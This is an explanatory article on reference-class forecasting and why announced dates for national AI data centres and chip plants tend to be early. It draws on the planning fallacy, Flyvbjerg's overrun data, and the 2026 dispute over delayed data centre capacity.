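# Reference-class forecasting for national AI infrastructure plans

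## What national AI infrastructure plans promise, and why their dates tend to be early

Reference-class forecasting predicts how long a project will take, or what it will cost, from the record of similar past projects instead of from the project's own plan. It grew out of psychology, and transport planners were the first to use it in practice. National AI infrastructure plans are a natural candidate for the method. In them, governments, usually with corporate partners, announce data centres for artificial intelligence, plants that make or package the chips, and the power supply to run them, with budgets and dates for the work.

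In *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, counted 184 government-backed AI projects in 67 countries by the middle of 2026, up from one in January 2023. Four in five of the projects that governments launched in the first half of 2026 were infrastructure rather than models or datasets. CNAS also totals investment in its index, *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, but warns that these totals combine announced roadmaps, signed contracts and money already spent, because the underlying documents do not reliably separate them.

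### Degrees of sovereign compute

Most of the infrastructure plans aim at sovereign compute, which means AI computing capacity located in a country and, in stronger senses, owned, controlled or supplied by it. A country can achieve the weakest sense years before the strongest, so a target date means little unless it is clear which sense it refers to.

In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu apply three tests to a country: how much AI computing stands on its territory, which countries the data centres' owners come from, and which countries the chip companies come from. They looked at nine cloud companies with roughly 70% of the world market. Most countries fail even the territorial test, because the researchers found AI chips in these companies' data centres in only 33 countries, as ITPro reported in *So much for data sovereignty*.

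A country can own AI infrastructure without controlling it. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) distinguishes legal sovereignty, meaning jurisdiction and formal ownership, from operational sovereignty, which depends on whether a country can monitor and command its computing, network and energy systems. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operated 18% of them, or 48% by investment value. Domestic operators accounted for 11% of the value, but no operator could be identified for another 36%, so the domestic share may be much higher. Some governments have responded with stricter demands. CSIS's *Sovereign Cloud–Sovereign AI Conundrum* describes countries that once asked for local data centres and now insist on full operational control, in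 some cases with majority local ownership.

Independence is hardest to achieve in supply. CNAS found chips from the American designer Nvidia in 45% of the infrastructure projects it tracks. Abu Dhabi's "sovereign AI cloud", for instance, is in the emirate and a government department sponsors it, but Oracle operates it and Nvidia supplies the chips. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) concludes that independence across the whole supply chain is infeasible for almost every country.

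### From wafer to working cluster

A designer such as Nvidia usually spends a year or more on a chip before physical production starts in a fab, a plant that makes chips on silicon wafers. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* describes how machines deposit, pattern and etch layers of material on each wafer in hundreds of steps, and how a second facility then cuts the wafer into individual chips, tests them and packages them. AI chips need advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory chips into one accelerator.

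An AI accelerator needs processor wafers, memory and packaging, and a shortage of any one holds up production. Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*. It also tends to be the step missing from claims of domestic production. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators in volume in Arizona. But according to the Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess*, all of those chips still go to Taiwan for packaging, and the American plants meant to take over that work will not start production before 2028.

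Assemblers then mount the accelerators in servers and the servers in racks. The racks need a building with heavy electrical and cooling equipment, and the building needs power from the grid or from on-site generation (also called behind-the-meter power). Before anyone can train or run a model, engineers must commission the site, which means testing its power, cooling and networks under load.

A computing site could open on time and still stand partly idle. The think tank interface raises this risk for the European Union's planned "AI gigafactories", a political name for what the industry calls GPU clusters. In the United States, the companies building the most advanced models provide steady demand for such sites, but Europe has few of those companies.

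### What "1 GW by 2028" can mean

Suppose a ministry announces "1 GW of AI computing by 2028". A gigawatt measures electrical power, not computing speed, and the figure may cover the whole site or only the servers. If cooling and electrical losses add 30% to the servers' own demand, a 1 GW site holds about 770 MW of servers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the typical capital cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, so the two readings would differ by about $10 billion.

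The date is just as ambiguous. "By 2028" may mean the first day of the year or the last, and it may refer to the first building or the full site. For Microsoft's Fairwater data centre, Epoch AI forecast a first phase in March 2026 and full operation eighteen months later, in September 2027. Together, these ambiguities mean that two readings of the same deadline can differ by two and a half years.

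The research firm SemiAnalysis describes American developers and landowners announcing projects based on preliminary power estimates, often without financing, grid studies or equipment orders. FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts, examined a 1 GW claim by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, counting only capacity due to be live by December 31, 2028. It found no named site, hosting partner or power contract, and the company's known funding was far below the $50–60 billion that a project of that size costs.

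A claim about a data centre may refer to any of these milestones:

1. Announcement: someone names a capacity, a place or a date.
2. Funding: a legislature appropriates the money, or lenders and investors commit it.
3. Site and permits: the developer controls the land and may build on it.
4. Power agreement: a utility or generator commits a stated amount of power from a stated date.
5. Equipment orders: the developer has contracts for chips, transformers and cooling.
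6. Construction start.
7. Energisation: power reaches the site.
8. First operation: the first building runs chips.
9. Full operation: the whole announced capacity can run.
10. Sustained use: paying or public users keep most of it busy.

The sequence of steps varies by project. Some developers clear land before they have a power agreement, and some order chips before they have permits. The late milestones for a chip plant are completing the building, producing the first wafer or package, and then reaching volume production with an acceptable share of working chips. The American chip-packaging company Amkor, for example, expects to complete its first Arizona factory in mid-2027 and to begin production there in early 2028.

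Researchers who compare data centres often use time to power, the time from a stated starting point, such as project approval, until a data centre first runs chips. The figure depends heavily on the starting point. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) measures from the announcement where possible and otherwise from the start of construction. Measuring from the announcement includes delays in securing power before construction, but usually not the wait for a permit. The paper measures to first operation and assumes another year before a 100 MW site reaches full capacity. For the operator Colt, it cites roughly three and a half years for projects in Mumbai and Chennai, but six years for a Mumbai data centre when counting from the land purchase.

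### The planning fallacy

Vague wording explains some missed dates, but not why projects finish late far more often than early. Explanations of this usually start with a story told by Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who won the 2002 Nobel prize in economics, and retold in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006).

Kahneman had joined a team of academics and teachers who were writing a curriculum for a new subject in Israeli high schools. Each member wrote down how many months the team needed to finish, and the estimates ranged from 18 to 30. A colleague then asked one member, an expert in curriculum development, how long similar teams had taken from a similar stage. The expert said that about 40% of them had eventually given up. Of the rest, he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. He thought the present team was, if anything,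 slightly below average in resources and potential. The team carried on and finished eight years later, but schools rarely used the curriculum.

The expert had made two forecasts of the same project. On his slip he had taken the inside view, a forecast based on the project's own tasks, people and foreseeable obstacles. His second answer took the outside view, a forecast based on the record of similar projects, which he had known all along but had not thought to use. That record showed both how long the successful teams took to finish and how many teams never finished, and it is easy to confuse the two. A forecaster who remembers only the teams that finished will be too optimistic, even if he gets their average time exactly right.

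This is a single anecdote based on one man's memory of other teams, but the same pattern also appears in experiments. Psychologists call it the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate the time and cost of a task even when one knows that most similar tasks have run late. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) cites a study in which psychology students gave "realistic" predictions of when they would finish their honours theses. The students took 55 days on average, 22 more than they had predicted, even though the researchers had asked them near the end of the academic year.

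Planned dates tend to be early partly because a cluster cannot start until its building, power supply and chips are all ready. Suppose a planner uses the median estimate for each, so that each has a 50% chance of being ready by the planned date. If the delays are independent, the chance that all three are ready is one in eight. Real delays often share causes, which raises the chance, but it can never exceed one half. A plan that combines reasonable estimates in this way will therefore usually set too early a date, even if no psychological bias affects the estimates.

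Outsiders who start from the official date and add a bit still tend to forecast too early, because people who begin from a number adjust too little, an effect called anchoring. In an experiment that Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe, researchers gave experienced estate agents a full file on a house and varied only the listing price, by up to 11% either way. The agents gave valuations that followed the listing price but denied that it had influenced them.

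### Honest error and deliberate error

Optimism bias is the sincere tendency to underestimate cost, time and risk. Strategic misrepresentation is the deliberate understatement of cost or time, or overstatement of capacity, to win approval, money or attention. Flyvbjerg argues that the two together explain bad forecasts better than poor data does. In the transport projects he studied, errors did not scatter around zero or shrink as methods improved, as they would have if poor data were the cause.

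Governments tend to pick the proposals that look cheapest and fastest, and those are disproportionately the ones that underestimated cost and time. This selection would make projects late on average even if every bidder were honest and unbiased. It is another reason to distrust the winning proposal's date, but it is not evidence that anyone lied.

Sometimes there is such evidence. When Joe Cahill, premier of New South Wales, launched the Sydney Opera House in 1959, he published a budget of seven million Australian dollars, which according to the architect's son was an eighth of the real one. An election was coming, and Cahill had construction start before the drawings were complete. A later premier recalled him telling his staff to "make such progress that no-one who succeeds me can stop this".

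Flyvbjerg expects optimism bias to matter most where political pressure is low and misrepresentation where it is high. National AI plans seem likely to have plenty of both. Few of the countries now entering the field have built a large AI cluster before, so their planners have little experience of their own to correct them. And the pressures toward an early date are strong:

- Prestige. Politicians like to leave monuments, and a country's first gigawatt site or first advanced fab is one.
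- Elections. The next vote usually comes before completion, so the minister who announces a date is often out of office when it falls due.
- Subsidy. Bidders compete for public money, and a later date makes a weaker bid. The European Commission drew 76 non-binding expressions of interest for its gigafactories. Some rules also reward an early milestone over a finished plant: the American tax credit for chip factories, now 35%, excludes projects that begin construction after December 31, 2026, which is a reason to break ground by then whether or not the rest is ready.
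- Rivals and partners. A bold date tells competitors that a country is in the race, and tells investors and chip suppliers that it is worth their attention. It does this work on the day of the announcement.

Suppliers also encourage early dates. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) describes Nvidia as a primary driver and beneficiary of the idea of AI sovereignty, which reportedly brings in about $30 billion of its revenue. Nvidia's ready-made "AI factories" can sometimes go into service in as little as 90 days. That presumably requires a building that already has power, so 90 days would be a poor guide for a national plan that still needs both.

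Private developers have a strong financial reason to build quickly. Phillips-Robins and colleagues tentatively estimate that a one-year delay costs a 100 MW American data centre about $550 million over its life, or 5.5% of its value. But wanting to build quickly doesn't give developers a reason to announce accurate dates, and some may announce ambitious ones to hurry their contractors.

### What depends on the dates

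Public money is most directly at stake. Tanner and colleagues warn that sovereign AI projects can leave governments with stranded or underused investment, and the risk grows if a site opens after its intended users have signed contracts elsewhere.

Electricity planners have to act years ahead, based on an announcement. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts 30 GW at about 5% of average power generation in the United States but 90% in Britain, so one gigawatt is around 3% of British generation. If a utility builds for that demand and the data centre opens three years late, somebody has to pay for the idle equipment. But the utility may cause a delay itself if it waits.

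Export controls can delay a national AI plan, as when American controls held up the chips for Kazakhstan's first supercomputer. American officials also depend on these plans' dates when they decide which foreign sites should receive chips, because chips allotted to a site without power go unused while supply is short. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) describes chip production as a binding constraint on the AI buildout in 2026, with new manufacturing capacity years away.

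Forecasts of AI progress depend on the same announcements. IAPS cites an estimate that about 40% of the growth in computing used to train AI models has come from using more chips, with the rest from better chips and longer training runs. Using more chips in one training run requires larger clusters, so a forecaster who accepts the announced dates for those clusters will expect new models before the clusters needed to train them are ready.

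## How a reference-class forecast is made, and how well it works

The curriculum expert's second answer was an informal reference-class forecast. Kahneman and Amos Tversky turned the idea into a procedure in 1979. They argued that forecasters go wrong mainly by neglecting distributional information, the spread of outcomes in similar past cases, and urged analysts to use all they could find. In 2003 Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, who studies business strategy, presented the procedure to executives in the *Harvard Business Review*.

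Even a slight push towards the outside view seems to help. Flyvbjerg cites an experiment in which new college students rated their future performance and on average expected to beat 84% of their peers. Another group first answered questions about their own and their peers' entrance scores, and gave ratings that were 20% lower but still overconfident. Both groups already knew about the scores, so the improvement came just from thinking about them.

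Bent Flyvbjerg, a planning researcher then at Aalborg University in Denmark, brought the method to large projects. He had collected the budgets and final costs of 258 road, rail, bridge and tunnel projects. None of the several hundred transport forecasts he had reviewed was a reference-class forecast. In 2004 he and the consultancy COWI wrote guidance for Britain's Department for Transport that gave planners a percentage to add to their cost estimates for each type of project.

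### The procedure

Published versions of the method have three or five steps. The version here has five, with the baseline as a separate step because mistakes about it are common.

A forecaster first chooses the reference class, a set of past projects similar enough to the planned one to base a forecast on. In *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry*, Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2018) consider 20 to 30 projects enough to get started, though more are better.

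Next, the forecaster chooses a baseline, the dated estimate from which to measure delay or overrun. A large project goes through many estimates between announcement and contract, and the later ones are usually more accurate. The forecaster therefore has to use estimates from the same stage for every project, including the new one.

Then comes the slow part, collecting outcomes. For each past project the forecaster finds the baseline and the actual result, and calculates:

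overrun = actual / baseline − 1

If a plant was scheduled to take 24 months and took 30, the overrun is 30/24 − 1, or 25%. The same formula works for cost, once the forecaster has removed inflation. Counting abandoned projects is also important, even though they have no overrun.

To form the distribution, the forecaster sorts the overruns from smallest to largest and reads off percentiles. These give the uplift, the percentage to add to a new baseline so that it has a chosen chance *p* of being enough:

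uplift at confidence *p* = the *p*-th percentile of past overruns

new estimate = baseline × (1 + uplift)

The uplift is the smallest overrun that at least a share *p* of the past projects stayed at or below. A project has a 50% chance of meeting its P50 date or cost, and an 80% chance of meeting its P80. Flyvbjerg recommends the P50 for investors with many projects, who can cover overruns on some with savings on others. For a single project with no further money to draw on, he recommends the P80 or higher.

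Finally, the forecaster places the new project in the distribution, assuming by default that it will do no better or worse than its predecessors. Planners nearly always have reasons to expect better, such as a cleverer contract or a stronger team. Flyvbjerg and Budzier distrust most of these reasons because they are still untested at the planning stage.

### A worked example

Suppose a ministry approves a project that it expects to take 30 months. A forecaster finds ten finished projects of the same kind (invented for this example) and measures how long each took from approval.

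| Project | Planned months | Actual months | Overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 19 | −5% |
| B | 24 | 24 | 0% |
| C | 40 | 44 | 10% |
| D | 20 | 23 | 15% |
| E | 30 | 36 | 20% |
| F | 24 | 30 | 25% |
| G | 20 | 27 | 35% |
| H | 30 | 45 | 50% |
| I | 20 | 36 | 80% |
| J | 24 | 84 | 250% |

Half of ten is five, so the P50 uplift is the fifth-smallest overrun, 20%, and the P50 estimate is 30 × 1.20 = 36 months. The P80 uplift is the eighth-smallest overrun, 50%, which gives 45 months. Only A and B finished within their original plans, so on this record the ministry's own 30 months has about a one in five chance. (Spreadsheet programs interpolate between neighbouring values, and would typically give uplifts of 22.5% and 56%.)

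Ten projects are too few for a precise forecast, and the error makes it optimistic. If the new project comes from the same population as the ten, it is equally likely to take any of the eleven places when all are ranked by overrun, smallest first. The chance that its overrun is no larger than the eighth of the original ten is therefore 8 in 11, or 73%, rather than 80%. A cautious forecaster would use the ninth overrun and predict 54 months. With 100 projects, the gap would be less than one percentage point.

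Abandoned projects lower the odds further, because a P80 calculated from finished projects has an 80% chance of being met only if the project is finished. If developers had started twelve such projects and abandoned two, the chance of finishing within the P80 estimate would be 10/12 × 80%, or about 67%.

### Fat tails

Project J raises the mean of the ten overruns from 26% to 48%. If J had taken twenty years instead of seven, the mean would be 113%, but the P50 and P80 would not change.

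A distribution has a fat tail when extreme overruns are common enough to dominate the average, as they are for dams. *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2019) presents data on 274 hydroelectric dams. Their median cost overrun was 32%, but the mean was 96%. The Višegrad dam in Bosnia had the largest overrun, 5,142%, which alone accounts for about 19 of those 96 percentage points.

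One common rule counts a result as an outlier if it is more than one and a half times the interquartile range above the upper quartile. If results followed a bell curve, about one in 300 would be that high. One in ten of the dams were, as were 6% of the 63 light-rail projects that Flyvbjerg and Budzier examined for the tram inquiry. They advise against deleting such cases, because extreme overruns typically come from several setbacks at once rather than from a single catastrophe like a war or an epidemic.

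When overruns have a fat tail, the average is a poor guide to a typical project. A planner who added the dams' mean overrun to a budget would be close to the P80 uplift, which is 104%. The median (P50) uplift for dams is much lower, at 34%, but it is a poor guide to the total for a portfolio. The standard advice to use the P50 for portfolios assumes that savings roughly offset overruns, which isn't true of dams. Total spending depends on the mean, so a government that funded many dams of similar size at the P50 should expect to run short by about 60% of their original budgets.

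Fixed contingencies do even worse. Planners often add about 10%, which the consultancy Oxford Global Projects criticises as arbitrary in *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals*. In the worked example, 10% would have been enough for three projects in ten. When Eurotunnel, the owner of the Channel Tunnel, sold shares to the public, it described 10% as a "reasonable allowance" for unforeseen construction costs. Construction went 80% over budget, according to *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, 2005).

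A single percentage also hides differences in how the risk is distributed. In the British guidance, the P80 uplifts for rail and for bridges and tunnels are almost the same, at 57% and 55%, but the P50 uplifts are 40% and 23%. Bridges and tunnels therefore look much safer than rail if only the P50 uplift is given.

### Overruns by type of project

The report on Muskrat Falls also compares dams with other energy projects, measured from the decision to build:

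| Type | Mean cost overrun | Share over budget | Mean delay | Share late | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 1% | 41% | 0% | 22% | 39 |
| Transmission | 8% | 40% | 8% | 12% | 50 |
| Wind power | 13% | 64% | 22% | 64% | 53 |
| Coal, gas, oil and diesel plants | 31% | 59% | 36% | 76% | 124 |
| Hydroelectric dams | 96% | 77% | 42% | 80% | 274 |

Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner published a wider comparison in their book *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), covering 25 types of project with mean cost overruns from 1% to 238%. The mean overruns for solar, transmission and wind are again 1%, 8% and 13%, but the mean for fossil-fuel plants is 16%, about half the earlier figure. Presumably the set of plants had changed, which would mean that a class average can halve without any change in how well people build power plants.

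Flyvbjerg and Budzier think the pattern reflects how people build. Fast, modular projects do best, and slow, bespoke ones do worst. A solar farm repeats one small factory-made unit thousands of times, and a fault in one panel doesn't hold up the rest. A dam is useless until it is nearly complete, and its builders don't know exactly what rock they'll find until they dig. Reactors do even worse than dams, and IT projects also have a bad record.

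AI infrastructure includes both modular work, such as racks of servers, and non-modular work, such as a country's first advanced fab. The table has no row for data centres or chip plants, so a forecaster must assemble those reference classes from other records. The low figure for transmission is easy to misuse because it excludes any time before the decision to build.

### How much the baseline matters

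The best illustration comes from Hong Kong. Flyvbjerg, Hon and Fok (2016), in *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's major roadworks projects*, gathered records of 25 large road projects and left out those that started before the government changed its estimating method in 1993. They then calculated uplifts for estimates from three stages of planning:

| Stage of the estimate | Cost, P50 | Cost, P80 | Time, P50 | Time, P80 |
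|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project enters the works programme | 13% | 44% | 26% | 75% |
| Government earmarks resources | 7% | 34% | 22% | 53% |
| Legislature approves funding, ready for tender | −1% | 14% | 8% | 26% |

By the time the legislature approved the money, the median cost estimate was almost exactly right, but time estimates were still too short. A completion date estimated early needed a P80 uplift nearly three times as large as one estimated late. More than half of a typical project's duration passed before construction began, so a forecaster who measured only from the start of construction would have missed most of it.

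According to Flyvbjerg and Budzier, the most common error in reference-class forecasting is applying overruns measured from contracts to earlier decisions. British transport guidance made a milder version of this mistake by applying data from final business cases to projects at the outline stage. A minister may announce an AI campus before any of these stages, in which case even the uplifts in the table's top row are probably too small.

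The Hong Kong cost uplifts apply to estimates without contingencies. The government's planners were already adding allowances for risk, and with those included, their early estimates tended to be too high. Adding an uplift to a budget that already contains a contingency may count the same risk twice, so it helps to check what an announced budget includes before adjusting it.

### The reference class problem

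Every project belongs to many classes with different track records, and mathematics alone can't determine which class is the right one. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In 1876 the logician John Venn discussed the chance that a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis would live to sixty-one. The estimate depends on whether one uses statistics on Englishmen of that age or on people with tuberculosis.

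Project forecasters usually have to choose between a small class of similar past projects and a larger class of less relevant ones. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025), a review of 61 papers, describes a study of 52 projects that found this trade-off. Forecasts became more accurate when the past projects shared more properties with the new one, but each added property shrank the class and made the results less reliable.

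The usual advice is to use statistical tests to decide which projects belong in the reference class. In the Muskrat Falls report, the 19 Canadian dams had a mean cost overrun of 41%, compared with 99% for dams elsewhere. Because the difference was not statistically significant, Flyvbjerg and Budzier kept all the dams in one class. That seems too quick, since a test could easily miss a real difference with only 19 cases and such a fat tail. The Canadian dams also had a mean delay of 13%, compared with 43% elsewhere, and that difference was significant. By the same rule, a forecaster would use all the dams to predict a Canadian dam's cost but would have reason to use only the Canadian ones to predict its completion date.

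Interested parties can exploit the choice of class. British guidance classified light rail as "non-standard" civil engineering, with a starting uplift of up to 66% on cost. The promoter of Edinburgh's tram treated it as "standard" civil engineering, for which the maximum was 44%, and then reduced that to 24% because of its risk management. The "standard" class in the underlying data consisted of three road projects, although a class of 46 rail projects was available at the time.

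For a new technology, there may be no good reference class. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) treats the method as inapplicable when designs are radically different. Flyvbjerg accepts that choosing a class is harder with unfamiliar technology, but thinks such technology is rare. Most projects are new to the people planning them but use technology that others have used before, and he expects the outside view to help most in these cases. Many national AI plans fit this description quite well, since a government planning its country's first large data centre may hire a contractor that has already built many.

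Several researchers have tried to avoid an all-or-nothing choice by giving more weight to the most similar projects. Lovallo and two colleagues did this in an experiment and got better forecasts than regression models did. But someone still has to judge which projects are similar. A simpler safeguard is to make the forecast with two or three defensible classes. If the resulting dates are close together, the choice of class matters little. If they are years apart, the forecaster should widen the range.

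### Tests of the method

The method's first recorded practical use was in October 2004, when the engineering firm Arup reviewed the business case for Edinburgh's Tram Line 2 for the Scottish Parliament. The promoter, tie, a company owned by the city council, had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for contingency and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. Arup applied the new rail uplifts of 40% and 57% to the base cost, which gave a P50 of £357 million and a P80 of £400 million.

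The scheme that went ahead was a different one, from the airport to Newhaven, so its final cost cannot be used to test Arup's figures, but it does offer a rough check on the rail class. In the final business case of December 2007, tie dropped the optimism uplift. Its budget of £498 million included 15% for risk, based on a computer simulation of the risks its staff had identified, and tie presented this as a P90. The rail class implied a P90 of nearly 70%. The actual overrun was 52% after inflation, between the class's P50 and P80. A P90 estimate had allowed 21 days for delay, but the trams started running about three years late.

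Edinburgh also built a shorter line than it had budgeted for, so the original plan would have overrun by more than 52%. Oxford Global Projects later prepared a *Reference Class Forecast for the York Place to Newhaven Project*, which covered the missing stretch.

tie had justified its approach by claiming that its P90 allowed more for risk than the official guidance did. Flyvbjerg and Budzier redid the calculation. The guidance required £72.6 million, and tie had allowed £51.6 million. Nor was bad forecasting the only problem. As The Edinburgh Reporter's *Edinburgh tram inquiry report published today* (2023) records, the inquiry's chairman, Lord Hardie, held tie, the city council and Scottish ministers principally responsible for the failure. That doesn't count against the outside view, though, because the reference class contains mismanaged projects too.

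Similarly, the planners of Canada's Niagara Tunnel set aside 36 weeks of contingency on the tunnelling contract to be 90% sure of the schedule, but the project finished 42 months late. These cases are evidence against inside-view P90s. However, Flyvbjerg and Budzier chose them after the outcomes were known, and two inside-view failures don't show how accurate reference-class forecasts are.

The Hong Kong study looks more systematic. The researchers removed one project at a time, calculated uplifts from the others, and checked whether those uplifts would have covered the removed project's overrun. The P50 uplift was enough in 9 of 18 cases and the P80 uplift in 14, or 78%. The researchers concluded that their reference class was robust.

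This test could hardly have failed. When one project is left out, the P50 uplift is the ninth-smallest overrun among the remaining 17. It therefore covers the omitted project in exactly nine of the 18 cases, those where that project's overrun was among the nine smallest. By the same reasoning, the P80 uplift covers 14. Under the paper's definition of an uplift, any 18 different numbers would produce these results, even numbers picked at random. The test confirms that the researchers calculated their percentiles correctly, but not that the next road will resemble the last 18. To test that, they would have to calculate uplifts from the older projects and try them on the newer ones. The Muskrat Falls report also derives uplifts for a future dam without testing them on later dams.

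Direct comparisons with conventional estimates are more informative, and Cantarelli and colleagues summarise many of them. In the largest, which used records of 420 public buildings in Turkey, reference-class forecasts improved on the original cost estimates. They did best before the design was complete, but simple regression and a related statistical method did better once there was a detailed design. That fits the Hong Kong figures, where late cost estimates needed little correction.

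Other results are mixed or hard to interpret:

- A Belgian team found that reference-class forecasts beat simulation and a standard progress-tracking method on a construction project, but only when the past projects were very similar to it.
- A study of 107 projects found reference-class forecasts more accurate than simulation. But the reference-class forecasts were for British projects and the simulations for American ones, so the countries may explain the difference.
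- For 110 Icelandic transport projects, the researcher saw no urgent need for the method, because the road authority's existing estimates were already good.
- For the cost of dismantling nine American nuclear plants, conventional estimates sometimes did better at moderate confidence levels, and reference-class forecasts did better at high ones.

Better forecasts don't automatically lead to better decisions. One team studied what would have happened if planners had used reference-class forecasts to choose among 57 World Bank-financed hydropower projects. The planners would have rejected some bad dams but also some good ones, and the portfolio as a whole would have done no better.

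The evidence supports using the method to correct early cost estimates for familiar kinds of project with a poor record. There is less evidence for using it to correct dates, because most of these studies tested costs. The Hong Kong figures do suggest, though, that dates need more correction than costs, and for longer.

### What the critics say

Peter Love, an Australian construction researcher, and various co-authors have argued with Flyvbjerg for years about why projects overrun. They attribute overruns mostly to complexity, uncertainty and honest mistakes. They also point out that large projects have teams of estimators, who may correct one another's optimism, and that some estimators are too pessimistic. Flyvbjerg replies, as he does to people who blame poor data, that the errors neither scatter around zero nor shrink over time.

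That rules out purely random error, but it doesn't show that planners are biased, because governments could produce the same pattern by favoring the lowest estimate. Forecasters don't have to resolve this dispute, because a reference-class forecast works whatever causes the overruns, as long as the same causes apply to the new project.

Love and colleagues also object to Flyvbjerg's baseline. He measures overruns from the decision to build, while they prefer to measure from the contract, when the parties have agreed what to build. Flyvbjerg replies that governments commit themselves at the decision to build, so the estimate made then is the one to check. The contract baseline suits a contractor's lender, but someone judging a national AI plan usually has only an early estimate, so Flyvbjerg's baseline is better here.

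A related complaint is that his figures count changes of scope as forecasting errors. If a city decides halfway through to build a longer line, the extra cost doesn't mean that anyone underestimated the shorter one. Flyvbjerg and Budzier reply that planners know scope tends to grow and should allow for it. This is persuasive for a finance ministry, which has to pay the bill whatever the reason, but less so when the project delivers something different from what the plan described. If two data centres each cost 50% more than planned, but one has twice its planned capacity and the other has half, they are not failures in the same sense. The solution is to record capacity as well as cost and time, and to compare cost per unit of capacity.

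The critics' strongest point is about access to data. Much of the evidence comes from a database that Flyvbjerg's group controls, and outsiders cannot check which projects are in it. His side has replied that the critics' own samples are unrepresentative, which may be true but doesn't make his data any easier to check. Open data would settle questions like the unexplained difference between 31% and 16% for fossil-fuel plants. The Hong Kong paper does list the individual cost overruns behind its validation test, so readers can see that the test could hardly fail.

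The best-known failure of reference-class forecasting in practice is Denmark's railway signalling programme. In January 2009 the Danish parliament granted 23.6 billion kroner to replace all the country's railway signals, a budget the rail agency had set using the method. The programme still missed its objectives. Themsen followed it over several years and concluded in *The Processes of Public Megaproject Cost Estimation* (2019) that the method does not produce more accurate estimates. He argues that people with stakes in the outcome shape every estimate, and that a statistical correction cannot remove their influence.

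One project's overrun is weak evidence about accuracy, because even a perfect method's P80 budgets should fail one time in five. But Themsen has a good reply to Flyvbjerg's claim that the method bypasses human bias. People choose the class and, more importantly, produce the baseline that the uplift multiplies. A promoter who expects a 40% uplift can cancel it by lowering the original estimate by 29%. Cantarelli and colleagues cite several papers, including some of Love's, that raise this possibility. Flyvbjerg doesn't deny the danger. He expects little demand for accurate forecasts where promoters benefit from misrepresentation, and would have independent bodies review promoters' figures and penalise misleading ones.

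Another defence for an outside forecaster is to look at how long past projects took as well as how far they overran. In the worked example, the ten projects had a median planned duration of 24 months, and eight of them finished within 44 months. Suppose the ministry had announced 15 months instead of 30. Adding the P80 uplift of 50% would give a forecast of 22.5 months, but only one of the ten projects finished that quickly.

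## AI data centres: announced capacity and delivered capacity

The obvious reference class for a planned national AI data centre is the large data centres that companies have built for AI chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that AI data centres first reached 100 MW in mid-2024, so few large projects have had time to finish, and those that have are disproportionately the quick ones. A project that broke ground in mid-2024 and takes four years will open in 2028, so an average of the projects finished by the end of 2026 will omit it and underestimate how long such projects take.

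One way to measure delivery is to list every project due by a certain date and check how many were finished by then. Several research firms tried something similar for projects due in 2026, and their findings ranged from half the capacity being late to almost nothing having changed.

### The dispute over 2026

Sightline Climate (2026), an energy market intelligence firm, started the argument in February when it forecast that 30–50% of the data centre capacity due in 2026 was unlikely to be running by the end of the year. Its sample was 777 data centres worldwide, each larger than 50 MW and announced since 2024. About 140 of them, totalling at least 16 GW, were due in 2026. Up to 11 GW of that capacity showed no sign of construction, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), although a typical build takes 12 to 18 months.

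These figures are hard to reconcile. If 30–50% of the 16 GW is late, 8 to 11 GW opens on time. Only about 5 GW was under construction, so another 3 to 6 GW would have had to go from no visible work to operation in ten months. Either the forecast understated the delays or Sightline had missed some construction.

The estimate also changed as it spread. By April, Bloomberg was using Sightline's figures for the United States alone, and other outlets soon wrote that half of American data centres had been delayed or cancelled. Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* notes that Sightline had counted only nine cancellations. In July, Patrizio's *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (2026) reported the same range from a firm called Currence. Currence is Sightline's new name, as its founders explain in Zou and Taylor's *The IPO boom is back, baby!*, and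 the numbers are the ones from February, so the July report is not a second estimate.

SynMax, which sells satellite monitoring of construction sites, reached a similar figure using a different method. The Financial Times used its data to report that about 40% of American projects due in 2026 were likely to be more than three months late. The companies denied being behind schedule, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*.

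SynMax observes from above when a developer clears the land and when the first structure goes up, then predicts an opening date from how long earlier builds took. SynMax's *You Knew Before the Financial Times Did* gives the example of a building due on June 30, 2026. The developer cleared the land in September 2025 but put up the first structures only in March 2026, so SynMax predicted April 2027. A project therefore counts as "late" here if a model predicts that it will miss the baseline date, which comes from the company's earnings guidance or a partner's database. Companies often move their dates quietly. SynMax now records the original date as well, and more projects would presumably be late when measured against it.

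SemiAnalysis replied in June with *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros, 2026), which reported that the firm's forecasts of North American capacity at the end of 2026 had barely changed over the previous six months. The forecast for data centres that hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) build for themselves had moved by about 1%, and the forecast for colocation (data centres whose owners lease space to others) by less than 5%.

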